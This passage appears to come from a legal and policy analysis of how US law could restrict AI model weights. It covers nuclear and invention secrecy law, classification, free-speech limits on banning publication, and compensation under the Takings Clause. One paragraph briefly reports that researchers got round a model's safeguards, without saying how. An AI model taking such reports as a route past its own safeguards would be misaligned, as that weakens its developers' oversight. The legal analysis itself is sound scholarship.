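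The developer's state of mind is harder to establish. Zhang and Henderson think a company's public warnings about nuclear risks would help the government show that the company had reason to expect harm. Bullock and colleagues doubt that the government could easily prove this in advance. General warnings are weak evidence about any particular model, and using them against a company would discourage it from issuing more. The government's case would be much stronger if a company had seen its model produce a workable design and published the weights anyway.

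Even a careful developer would struggle to check its own model for secrets, because engineers without clearance don't know what the secrets are and can't compare the model's answers with a real weapon. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a testing procedure. The largest laboratories can ask officials informally, but smaller developers lack those contacts.

Bullock and colleagues describe a way to turn the Act into a licensing system. The Energy Department already issues permits for access to restricted data, and it could declare by regulation that models which fail certain safety criteria are likely to produce such data and so need a permit. They think this somewhat unlikely without a new statute. The Act, like the select agent law, would not cover a model whose only dangerous ability was hacking.

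### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers a much wider range of technology, but only if someone applies for a patent. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, sets out the procedure:

1. The Patent Office screens applications against a list of sensitive subjects and sends the ones it flags to a defence agency or another interested agency.
2. If the head of that agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold both publication and the patent. (A Patent Office notice in the Federal Register (2025) confirms that the Commissioner has no choice.)
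3. The inventor, and anyone else who knows of the invention, may not disclose it. A breach can lead to a fine, up to two years in prison and the loss of the patent.
4. The order lasts one year. The office can renew it for up to a year at a time, as often as an agency says that the national interest requires it.
5. The inventor can petition for release and, if that fails, appeal to the Commerce Secretary.

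The current list of subjects that can lead to a secrecy order is classified. The 1971 version included inflatable boats and solar generators as well as chemical weapons. An inventor who doesn't know why the government objects will find it hard to write a persuasive appeal.

At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the Patent Office's figures. In the previous twelve months, the office had issued 356 new orders, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. Most orders cover inventions made by the government or its contractors. The office issued none to private inventors that year, compared with 25 the year before. The video talk *Your patent sucks* gives more recent figures of 6,543 orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors in the 2025 fiscal year.

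An inventor can ask the agency that requested the secrecy order to pay for the damage it causes. If they can't agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. For example, if she claims $10 million and the agency considers $4 million fair, it can pay up to $3 million and she can sue for the other $7 million. The loss is hard to prove because she can't show the invention to the buyers whose offers would establish its value. Nestor quotes a 1980 congressional report that called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

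A secrecy order may be lifted too late to benefit the inventor much. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of the inventions released in 2018 had since received a patent, the Patent Office had no record of any that had.

The Act's main weakness for AI is that it depends on patent applications. A company can't patent weights and usually prefers to keep its training methods as trade secrets, so it has little reason to send the government anything to screen. A company that wants to give its model away doesn't need a patent either.

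Another gap Nestor points out is that an inventor may publish first and still apply for a patent within a year. Reforms that took effect in 2013 widened this exception. AI researchers often post a paper as soon as they have a result, and a secrecy order can't withdraw it. She proposes narrowing the exception for inventions under secrecy orders, warning inventors which subjects are sensitive, and making it easier to challenge an order in court.

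### Official secrets and trade secrets

The difference between a trade secret and an official one appears when somebody wants to speak.

| | Trade secret | Executive Order 13526 | Atomic Energy Act | Invention Secrecy Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How secrecy begins | The owner keeps the information to itself | An official classifies it | Automatically | An agency has the Patent Office issue an order |
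| Who can choose to end it | The owner | The government | The government | The government |
| After a leak | Protection ends once the information is generally known | The information stays classified | The information stays restricted | The order stays in force |
| A stranger who independently makes the same discovery | May use and publish it | May use and publish it, if the work has no government link | Is under the same restriction | May use and publish it, unless the stranger also receives an order |

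If Congress let officials classify a private company's model weights, the weights would still be the company's trade secret. Publishing them lawfully would require consent from both the company and the government. If the government later declassified them, the company could still keep them secret.

Information can remain legally classified after it becomes public. In the earlier example of a stolen model, classified weights would still have been classified on day 30, so a government engineer could have been forbidden to open a file that hobbyists were improving. After WikiLeaks published US diplomatic cables in 2010, federal agencies told their employees not to read the cables on ordinary office computers. A continuing duty of secrecy helps the government punish people who spread the file, but it doesn't get the file back.

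### If officials could classify private weights

If Congress extended Executive Order 13526 to private models and an official classified a model, everyone able to copy its weights would need a security clearance. The select agent rules also require people to be cleared for access, but through an FBI records check. A security clearance involves a much deeper investigation, and normally only US citizens can get one. Even permanent residents, whom export law treats like Americans, would lose access.

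Suppose a company has 400 employees with access to a model's weights, and 100 of them are not citizens (both numbers are invented). Those 100 would have to stop work on the model at once. The other 300 would need clearances, which often take months, so the company would need temporary permission just to keep the model running.

Under the order, even a customer with clearance could see the information only if they needed it to perform or assist a government function. The company could sell the weights to the Defense Department or its contractors, but not to a law firm that wanted to summarise documents. The order does allow for sharing secrets with private companies that run critical infrastructure, so a bank or hospital might get a model like Mythos to find flaws in its systems, provided it had cleared staff and secure computers. Volunteers in several countries who maintain widely used free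 software would have little chance of getting it.

The company might still be able to sell the model's answers. An official could classify the weights but leave ordinary answers unclassified, since a customer who asks for a summary learns nothing about the weights. The model would then have to answer the public from a classified system, which the government normally keeps off the internet. Distillation would also remain possible. The order lets officials classify a collection of individually harmless items that together reveal something sensitive, and a million answers might qualify. But officials could not apply that rule to customers who each held a few hundred answers until a distiller had combined them.

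Foreign researchers would need the US government's consent to test a classified model. The US can share classified information with allied governments, so Britain's AISI might still test the model, but a university laboratory in Toronto probably could not.

### Proposals to classify AI research

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a scheme that would also classify research methods. They treat it as a companion to government approval of new models. Approval would control what a company releases, while classification would stop its researchers from publishing methods that let others build the same models.

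This addresses a weakness in controls on weights. A model may fill a terabyte, but a researcher can explain a better way to train one in a ten-minute conversation. Mark and Scher also recall that physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before the government did. In 1940, scientists in the United States withheld several papers, probably the most important of which showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Withholding that one result may have delayed Germany by years. The physicists acted voluntarily, so the episode supports secrecy more clearly than it supports a law, although any one of them could have broken the secrecy by publishing.

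Mark and Scher model their classification scheme on the Atomic Energy Act, but conclude that no agency has the power to classify private AI research, so Congress would have to grant it explicitly. They expect free speech to be the main legal obstacle, because the scheme would forbid scientists to publish their own work.

Federal rulemaking is also slow. Mark and Scher calculate that an ordinary rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open to public comment, and another 90 days in final review. That is seven or eight months, longer than the lead in hacking ability that AISI found closed models had over open ones. Exceptions for military matters and emergencies might shorten the process, and Mark and Scher want Congress to add more exemptions to the law.

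Secrecy rules for AI models would probably be harder to enforce than those for nuclear secrets. Building a bomb requires plutonium as well as knowledge, but someone who learns a training method may need only computers that anyone can rent. Leaks spread quickly, as they did in 2023 when Jack Teixeira of the Air National Guard shared secret documents in online chat rooms. Prosecutors may hesitate to bring a case because a public trial can expose more secrets.

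Zhang and Henderson are more sceptical. They suggest that if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets from public sources, the government might do better to focus on later steps towards a weapon than on controlling information. This is persuasive for nuclear weapons, because the state can guard the plutonium, but less so for hacking, where the attacker needs no rare material and intervening later would mean repairing millions of computers.

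Foreign research would weaken the scheme further. If a Chinese laboratory published a method that the United States had classified, American scientists might be the only ones unable to discuss it. Secrecy is therefore easier to justify for a particular result that nobody else has than for a whole field. Executive Order 13526 already restricts classification in a similar way. It forbids officials to classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security, or to classify anything in order to restrain competition. An AI law would need both limits, especially since hiding one company's method could let its rivals take over the market. It would also need shorter secrecy periods than the order's, which last ten years unless the official sets a different date.

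### Safety research and outside scrutiny

The dispute over the federal review framework shows how officials can keep AI policy secret without classifying it. A coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, Stan reported in September. Those who defend withholding it cite national security and the fact that the document is still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Because the framework is not classified, it lacks the modest protections of Executive Order 13526, which requires an end date for classification, forbids officials to classify information to hide their mistakes, and lets people with authorised access challenge a classification.

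*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that treating access to advanced AI as a security matter leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say in the consequences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related argument that people should not have to trust an institution about an AI system's high-stakes outputs when they could have evidence to check.

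Secrecy would also slow the work of making models safe. Researchers at Amazon were able to get round Fable 5's safeguards because they had access to the model. If the model and the technique had been classified, a developer without cleared staff could not have learned of the problem and checked its own models for it. Criminals can use a published working attack before developers respond, so some delay in publication is sensible. A government could reduce the slowdown in safety work by clearing outside researchers to examine classified models. They could warn the developer and officials, but other scientists could not check their findings.

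## Free-speech limits on forbidding the publication of weights

Suppose Congress made it a crime to post the weights of any model that can break into a defended hospital network. A company that wanted to publish such a model would challenge the law as a violation of its First Amendment right to free speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or model weights are speech, so both sides would mostly argue from lower-court cases about bombs, encryption and plastic guns.

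The amendment restricts the state and not private companies. Anthropic could keep Mythos from the public without giving anyone a constitutional claim.

### How courts review a restriction

A judge first decides whether the law restricts speech. If it doesn't, the government needs only a rational reason for it, and most safety laws would pass. If it does, the test depends on whether the law targets speech for its content. Mark and Scher use public service announcements as an example. A ban on showing cannabis in them is content-based because it depends on the subject. It must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored law, and few laws pass. A ban on televising any public service announcement after 10 pm is content-neutral and gets intermediate scrutiny. The government then needs only an important interest and a law that substantially serves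 it while leaving other ways to communicate.

Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech in advance instead of punishing the speaker afterwards. In 1971 the government asked the Supreme Court to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Under the standard that came out of the case, the government can block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

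A licensing scheme is also a prior restraint, but a more acceptable one. Mark and Scher list the safeguards it needs: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. A content-neutral scheme that regulates only the time, place and manner of speech does not need these safeguards.

A criminal law that punishes publication afterwards usually avoids the special presumption against prior restraints. But to keep the weights from spreading, the government would want an order blocking publication in advance, which is the hardest kind to get.

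### The hydrogen bomb article

The government has once won an order forbidding the publication of nuclear secrets. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear weapons information regardless of who produces it. A federal judge forbade publication, finding the danger grave enough to justify the order.

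About six months later a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped the case. No appeals court ruled on the order, so *United States v. The Progressive* doesn't bind other courts.

Writing in 2025, Mark and Scher point out that everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas AI had not yet shown comparable destructive power. The government has better evidence now, since Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws. It would still have to prove that the particular model is dangerous and explain why stopping its release would prevent the harm. The second would be difficult if another developer were likely to publish an equally capable model within months.

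### Encryption source code

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it, but export rules required him to get a government licence first. In 1999 a divided panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled for him. It held that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas and check one another's work. It also held that the licensing rules were an invalid prior restraint because they gave officials too much discretion and placed too few procedural limits on them. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but the government relaxed the rules and the rehearing never happened.

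Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption code on his website. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code generally, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read either. But it held that the government may regulate what code does, subject to intermediate scrutiny. It returned the case to the trial court without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

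If weights are speech, extending export controls to published weights would create some of the same defects that the court found in the encryption rules in *Bernstein*. Publication would require a government licence under the 2018 export statute, which exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies.

### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. The State Department made it take the files down in 2013, and federal courts refused to let it repost them while it sued. The department settled in 2018. As *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts, New Jersey then ordered the company to stop publishing the files and passed a law making it a crime to give anyone in the state who isn't a licensed manufacturer files that can program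 a 3D printer to make a gun.

The company lost its challenge on 12 February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous appeals panel, agreeing that the First Amendment can cover code but rejecting the claim that all code is speech. She reasoned that code often has a purely functional use, while a musical score has none. An act such as robbing a bank isn't speech, even if it may be the most instructive way to teach others how to do it.

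Under her approach, judges must look at the facts of each case:

- the technical nature of the code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom, including whether the recipient is a machine
- the purpose of the code
- what, if anything, it communicates.

The company asserted that its files had technical, artistic and political value without explaining what each one did. The trial judge dismissed the case but gave the company a chance to add details. It appealed instead, and the panel upheld the dismissal. The ruling therefore sets out a way to decide, but it doesn't determine whether gun files are speech or whether the New Jersey law would survive if they were. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even concluded that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protection for their code, because the panel accepted that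 some code qualifies.

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), ask the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the ruling conflicts with *Junger*, where the court treated code as speech first and considered its function only when judging the government's reasons. They add that the files don't run by themselves, since making a gun also takes equipment, materials and human judgment. The Supreme Court's docket page, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that the justices asked New Jersey for a response in September and that the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The Court has not yet decided whether to hear the case.

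### Are weights speech?

The simplest argument against protecting weights as speech is that no person writes or reads them, since an automatic process sets the numbers and a computer multiplies them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher agree. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, which engineers write, discuss and teach, but not the weights.

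Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and write that the court in *Bernstein* denied object code protection. According to Krause, however, the judges gave no opinion on object code because they had no evidence about its expressive uses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 case about a program for unlocking DVDs, another appeals court presumed that both source code and object code are speech when one programmer sends them to another. So even if weights are like object code, whether they are protected speech is less settled than Mark and Scher suggest.

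The argument for First Amendment protection starts from what language models produce. An essay in Lawfare argues that the models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech", which would subject restrictions on them to strict scrutiny. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that a model's answers are speech and not conduct. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) concludes that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

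This argument has a gap, because a thing that produces speech, such as a printing press, need not be speech itself. But a law aimed at presses would still burden publishers, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The First Amendment also protects listeners. Even if the weights are not speech, someone who uses an open-weight model to draft pamphlets could argue that a ban takes away both a tool for speaking and a source of things to read.

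Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. When ChatGPT names Paul as the best Beatle, its user and everyone at OpenAI may disagree with that answer, so it is hard to describe as one person's message to another. But the essay accepts that the First Amendment has some bearing on weights and outputs.

Under Krause's approach, two publishers of the same file could have free-speech claims of different strength. A company that posts weights only so that people can run them would have a weak claim. A university laboratory that posts them with a paper, so that other scientists can check its results and study the model's internal workings, would be doing something close to what Bernstein did. A court could recognise the laboratory's claim and still uphold a ban, as the court did in *Corley*, if the law targeted what the file can make a computer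 do.

The kind of danger a ban targets may also affect how strictly a judge reviews it. A judge might apply strict scrutiny to a ban on models that explain how to make a biological weapon, because it depends on the content of their answers, whereas a ban on models that can break into networks depends on what they do. Mark and Scher think a ban based on content could survive, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. The case gives weaker support to a ban on publication, however, because the charity planned to work directly with known groups, which the Court distinguished from speaking independently to the public.

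### Safeguards for a licensing law

Vagle's October 2026 proposal to build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime, whether or not weights are speech, is a sensible precaution. The safeguards would take some time and effort, but without them a court could strike down the whole scheme if weights are speech, perhaps just as a company is preparing to publish a dangerous model.

*Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, suggests how review before publication could work. The Supreme Court held that a censor must quickly either approve a film or go to court, and that any restraint before the court's decision must be short. Under a similar rule for weights, a regulator might have 30 days to test a model and then have to approve publication or ask a judge to forbid it. The model would stay unpublished while the judge considered the request. The government would have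 time to act before an irreversible release, but the regulator could not block publication indefinitely on its own.

The safeguards would rule out some features of existing practice, such as the classified threshold in the voluntary federal review, which is hard to reconcile with clear standards. Drug approval requires a company to prove that its product is safe, so a system modelled on it would put the burden of proof on the developer, although the safeguards require the censor to prove that the speech is dangerous. Congress could avoid this problem by requiring developers to hand over their test results but leaving the regulator to prove the danger in court.

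### Why the owner's wishes matter in court

Courts regularly forbid people to publish trade secrets, often without any evidence that publication would endanger anyone. The leading case on free speech and such orders is *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*. The association licensed a secret system for scrambling films on DVDs. In 1999 DeCSS, a program that unscrambled the films, appeared on the internet. The association said the program's makers had extracted the secret from a licensed player in breach of the licence terms. Andrew Bunner, a Californian, reposted the program, and in January 2000 a trial judge ordered him to take it down.

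A state appeals court lifted the order as a prior restraint, but the California Supreme Court disagreed in 2003. It accepted that the program was speech, but held that the order was not a prior restraint because it was content-neutral and responded to earlier wrongdoing. The court considered the order content-neutral because it protected the association's property whatever the program expressed. In reaching that decision, the court assumed that the secret still existed and that Bunner had reason to know someone had obtained it improperly. It sent the case back for a closer look at the evidence.

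In 2004 the appeals court found that DeCSS had spread so widely by the time of the trial judge's order that there was probably no secret left to protect. The order therefore burdened Bunner's speech without sufficient reason and was an unlawful prior restraint. In the earlier example, an order against publishing the leaked weights would be unlawful for the same reason by day 30.

*Corley* also concerned DeCSS, but the film studios relied on a copyright statute that forbids distributing tools for unlocking protected works. That ban didn't depend on secrecy, and the court upheld the order against posting the program. A statutory ban can therefore remain enforceable after trade-secret protection is lost, although people could still find DeCSS elsewhere.

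A company whose engineer has stolen its model's weights can ask a judge to stop their publication. The company needs to prove that it owns a secret and that the engineer took it, and it would win the same order for a harmless model. If the government instead wants to stop the company itself from publishing the weights, there is no theft or broken promise to rely on, so the government must justify the order by the harm that publication would cause. The company now opposes the order, and the judge has to protect its rights as a speaker.

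Even an owner who objects to publication can lose in court to a publisher who took no part in the theft. In 1999 a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a website from posting Ford's confidential documents, because the order would have been a prior restraint. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) the Supreme Court protected a broadcaster that played an illegally recorded call about a public issue, but it expressly left open whether the same protection extends to trade secrets. Under *Bartnicki*, a journalist who obtained leaked test results showing that a company had hidden a danger would have a strong claim to publish them, much stronger than the claim of someone reposting a terabyte of weights.

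### Which restrictions could survive

If weights are not speech, the First Amendment would permit nearly any ordinary restriction on the files themselves. If they are, the design of the law matters:

| Restriction | Likely result if weights are speech | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security rules for companies holding unpublished weights | Survives | The rules leave the company free to publish |
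| Ban on sending weights to particular foreign military users | Probably survives | It covers few recipients and serves a strong interest |
| Government licence to publish, based on tested hacking ability and with safeguards | Has a fair chance | It targets function and gives the owner a quick route to court |
| Ban on giving weights to anyone unregistered | Uncertain | It forbids publication in effect |
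| Ban on publishing any advanced model's weights | Probably fails | It covers many harmless models |
| Ban on possessing weights that are already public | Probably fails | It burdens many lawful users and prevents little harm |

Courts have been fairly willing to uphold limits on transfer. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 case in which a federal judge in Arizona refused to dismiss charges against an engineer who was accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software and who argued that code is speech. The New Jersey gun law also restricts transfer. It lets only licensed manufacturers receive the files, which makes its structure close to that of a select agent rule for weights. If the Supreme Court takes the New Jersey case, its ruling could largely settle whether Congress can copy that structure.

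A rule restricting possession of a model's weights is most likely to survive a free-speech challenge while only a few companies hold the model privately. It is less likely to survive if it also forbids those companies to publish the weights, because a court would consider the rule's effect as well as its wording. A ban on explaining how to train a model would be harder to defend than any limit on the weights, because an explanation is speech under any theory of what counts as speech.

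The government could also ask the owner of the weights to agree not to publish them. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review before publication, and awarded the government the profits he made by breaking it. A developer that promised not to publish its weights in return for a government contract would have a weaker speech claim than one that had made no such promise.

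Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, wants people to bring test cases arguing that creating, distributing and using advanced AI is protected expression. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, doubts that courts would go that far. If they did, he predicts, the government would respond by stopping companies from training such models or by limiting who can obtain and run them. Winning the right to publish weights could therefore leave supporters of open models with fewer advanced models to publish.

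## When the government must pay for restricting or seizing a model

A developer that loses a free-speech case may still be able to demand compensation from the government. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". The clause covers seizure, and since 1922 the Supreme Court has also applied it to some restrictions on property that the owner keeps, called regulatory takings.

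Stronger private rights in models could make public controls more expensive. Only someone who owns property can claim compensation, and the claim grows with the property's value. If Congress gave developers a new exclusive right in model weights so that they could sue strangers who copied a leaked file, each developer's property would be more valuable, and a later ban on using the model might cost taxpayers more.

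The clause seldom stops a federal control from taking effect, though. The Supreme Court has held that judges should not block a taking that Congress authorised if the owner can sue for payment afterwards. A developer might win billions of dollars in the Court of Federal Claims years later, but the control would stay in force in the meantime. The main risk to containment is that officials will not act because they fear the cost of compensation.

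### Whether a model is property

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Companies that wanted to sell pesticides had to give their research data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which could use one company's data to judge a competitor's application. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause if state law treats them as property. Whether the EPA had taken Monsanto's secrets depended on when the company submitted them. From 1972 to 1978 Congress promised confidentiality, so a company that submitted data in those years could claim payment if the agency broke the promise. Companies that submitted data before 1972 had no such promise, and those that submitted it after 1978 could read in the statute how the agency would use it, so neither group could claim payment.

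The weights of a closed model would probably count as property under *Monsanto* while they stay secret. Patents may have less protection. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, notes that a federal appeals court held in 2006 that patent owners have no constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents. In 2018 the Supreme Court called patents "public franchises", which the executive branch can cancel in some circumstances. Congress might therefore ease the tension between property rights and public controls by making any new right in weights a franchise that reserves the power to restrict dangerous models.

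Trade-secret cases such as *Monsanto* are much more useful to a developer fighting a transparency law than to one fighting a containment law. The Court in *Monsanto* described the right to exclude others as central to a trade secret. A law that makes a company publish its secrets destroys that right, but a ban on publishing the weights leaves it intact and removes only the owner's freedom to give others access.

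### Physical appropriation and total loss

If the government physically takes property, it must pay, however good its reasons. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a price-support scheme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year. The growers kept a right to share in any profit when the government sold the raisins. The Supreme Court still found a taking, and held that the rule protects movable goods as well as land.

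Copying a model's weights is harder to classify than seizing physical goods such as raisins. If officials copied the weights onto a government computer and left the company's own copy alone, the company could still sell access. A court might call the copying an appropriation because it overrode the company's right to exclude others. Or it might follow *Monsanto*, which treated the EPA's use of data as a form of regulation.

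If the government has not appropriated anything, the owner can argue that a restriction destroyed all the property's value. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and two years later the state barred him from building on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule leaving land with no economically beneficial use is automatically a taking, unless property or nuisance law already forbade the use.

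Developers would like this rule to cover models, but it probably applies only to land. The fullest recent discussion is the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), about an Oregon law that lets officials publish drugmakers' trade secrets when the public interest requires it. The judges refused to use the total-loss rule for three reasons:

- The Supreme Court had not used it in *Monsanto*, its only case on a taking of trade secrets.
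- *Lucas* concerned land, and the opinion in that case warned owners of other property that new regulation might make it worthless.
- Some disclosures would reveal only part of a secret, so they would not destroy all its value.

Other judges have disagreed. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), tobacco companies challenged a Massachusetts law that made them report the ingredients of each brand to the state, which could then publish them. Two judges, a majority of the federal appeals court panel, struck down the law for different reasons. One thought that publishing a trade secret destroys it completely, so the total-loss rule applied. The other would have limited that rule to land, but found a taking after weighing the companies' expectations and losses against the public benefit, which the state had shown only to be possible. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has struck down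 an entire statute for taking trade secrets without payment. Because the two judges applied different tests, the case gives later courts little guidance on which one to use.

### The balancing test

Most takings claims over AI models would fall under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owners of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The Supreme Court found no taking and gave three factors to weigh: the restriction's economic impact on the owner, how much it interferes with the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action.

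Owners usually lose under this test, even when the economic impact is severe. In an older case from 1915, the Court let Los Angeles close a brickyard even though the land's value fell from about $800,000 to $60,000. Judges also compare the loss with the value of the whole property. A company barred from selling a model abroad loses all its foreign sales, but only part of the model's value. Courts have not settled whether the "whole property" is one model or everything the company has trained. If a $10 billion model became worthless, the loss would be total under the first definition, but only a fifth of a $50 billion collection under the second.

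An AI company's expectations depend on when it invested. A developer that began training in 2022 can say that nobody then needed a government licence to release a model. One that began in late 2026 knew about the January 2025 export rule on weights and the June 2026 order against Anthropic, and would find it harder to argue that a new restriction was unexpected.

The third factor is the vaguest. It favours the government when a safety rule applies to every dangerous model, and the owner when an order targets one company for reasons that would apply equally to its rivals.

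### Sale bans, permits and wars

Several lines of cases help the government. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders challenged a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, including objects lawfully acquired before the ban. The Supreme Court found no taking, even though the ban had removed the most profitable use of the objects, because the traders could still keep them, give them away or charge people to look at them. A developer banned from publishing a model's weights is far better off than the feather traders, since the developer can still sell access to the model.

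The government may not have to pay even if it forbids possession. In 2018 it reclassified bump stocks, devices that make a semi-automatic rifle fire much faster, as machine guns, and told owners to destroy or surrender them. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court denied the owners compensation. It reasoned that they had always held the devices subject to an existing ban on machine guns and to an agency's power to interpret that ban. (In 2024 the Supreme Court decided that bump stocks are not machine guns. That removes the basis for treating these particular owners this way, but a valid older ban could still limit what an owner has.)

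No ban of this kind yet covers AI models. If Congress passed one now, the owner of a model trained afterwards would be in much the same position as the court said the bump-stock owners were in, even if officials declared the model dangerous only later.

Court decisions about foreign trade are especially unfavourable to owners. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), the government revoked a company's permits to import rifles from Yugoslavia. The court found no taking because the company's hope of selling the rifles in the United States had depended entirely on the permits. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), American engineers lost their contracts with a Libyan oil company when the president imposed sanctions. The court held that anyone who does business abroad must expect the government to respond to world events, and that relations with Libya were visibly worsening when the engineers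 signed.

*Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988) is closer still to a ban on a dangerous model. With the government's encouragement, companies had spent over $200 million on a plant in South Carolina to reprocess used nuclear fuel. The government then stopped the project because it feared that reprocessing, which produces plutonium, would help other countries make bombs. The court denied compensation because nobody has a protected right to use property in a way that endangers the public. But the plant needed permission to operate and had never received it, whereas an AI company doesn't need permission.

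In wartime, the government has more freedom to destroy or restrict property without paying for it. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court refused to award payment for oil companies' depots that the US Army had destroyed in Manila in December 1941 to keep them from the advancing Japanese. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court held that an order closing gold mines so that miners and equipment could go to more useful work was not a taking, partly because the government had not taken possession of the mines. When the government did take over coal mines during a wartime strike, it had to pay. So even in wartime, shutting down a model would probably cost the government less than taking it over. Neither *Caltex* nor *Central Eureka* clearly applies in peacetime.

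### Four measures against a $10 billion model

Suppose a company has a closed model that a buyer would pay $10 billion for. In this invented example, $5 billion of the value comes from American customers, $3.5 billion from foreign customers, $1 billion from the company's own use of the model in research, and $0.5 billion from the option to publish the weights. Congress is considering four measures:

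| | Loss to the owner | Value left | Closest precedent | Payment required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on open release | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | *Andrus* | Almost certainly not |
| Export ban | $4 billion | $6 billion | *Mitchell Arms*, *Chang* | Probably not |
| Total deployment ban | $9 billion | $1 billion | *Allied-General* | Uncertain |
| Seizure of all copies | $10 billion | Nothing | *Horne* | Almost certainly |

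The export ban costs $4 billion because it would also stop the company from publishing the weights. The company could argue that American software has normally needed no export permission. That argument makes its case somewhat stronger than the rifle importer's, but the company would still keep 60% of the model's value.

The outcome of the deployment ban is the hardest to predict. A 90% loss is serious, though about the same as the brickyard owner's. If tests showed that the model could break into hospital networks and that no safeguard reliably prevented it, the government would probably not have to pay. The company would have a strong claim if the model were no more dangerous than those its rivals were still selling. If the ban also covered the company's own research, the total-loss rule could decide the case, but only if the court applied it to property other than land.

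An order to delete every copy of the weights might not count as seizure, since the government would get nothing. In the bump-stock case, the owners had to destroy or surrender their property without payment, but an older law already limited their rights to it. A developer whose rights had no such limit could argue that deletion leaves it as badly off as seizure would.

The government would need legal authority to seize a model, as well as money to compensate its owner. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution, even to keep them running during the Korean War.

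### Putting a price on the loss

Compensation normally equals the property's market value on the day the government takes it, which is the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. It does not depend on what the company spent on training or how much the government gains. A model's special value as a weapon therefore counts only if private buyers would also have paid for it.

The main difficulty is that a model loses value quickly. Suppose the $10 billion figure is based on two years of steady profits, but the evidence shows that a rival will publish an equivalent model after six months, ending those profits. The model is then worth about $2.5 billion. The two sides would probably spend much of the trial arguing about what competitors were about to release.

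Valid restrictions also lower a model's price, since buyers won't pay much for a model they can't legally use. The government might be tempted to ban a model and then buy it at the reduced price. Courts generally prevent this by ignoring any loss in value that the government caused as part of the same project when they calculate compensation.

When the government takes over a business temporarily, it owes something like rent, but it often owes nothing for a temporary restriction. In 2002 the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking, because the land would recover its value when the freeze ended. If the $10 billion model earned its value evenly over two years, a three-week shutdown would cost its owner about $290 million, less than 3% of that value. Anthropic would therefore have had a weak claim for the sales it lost in June 2026.

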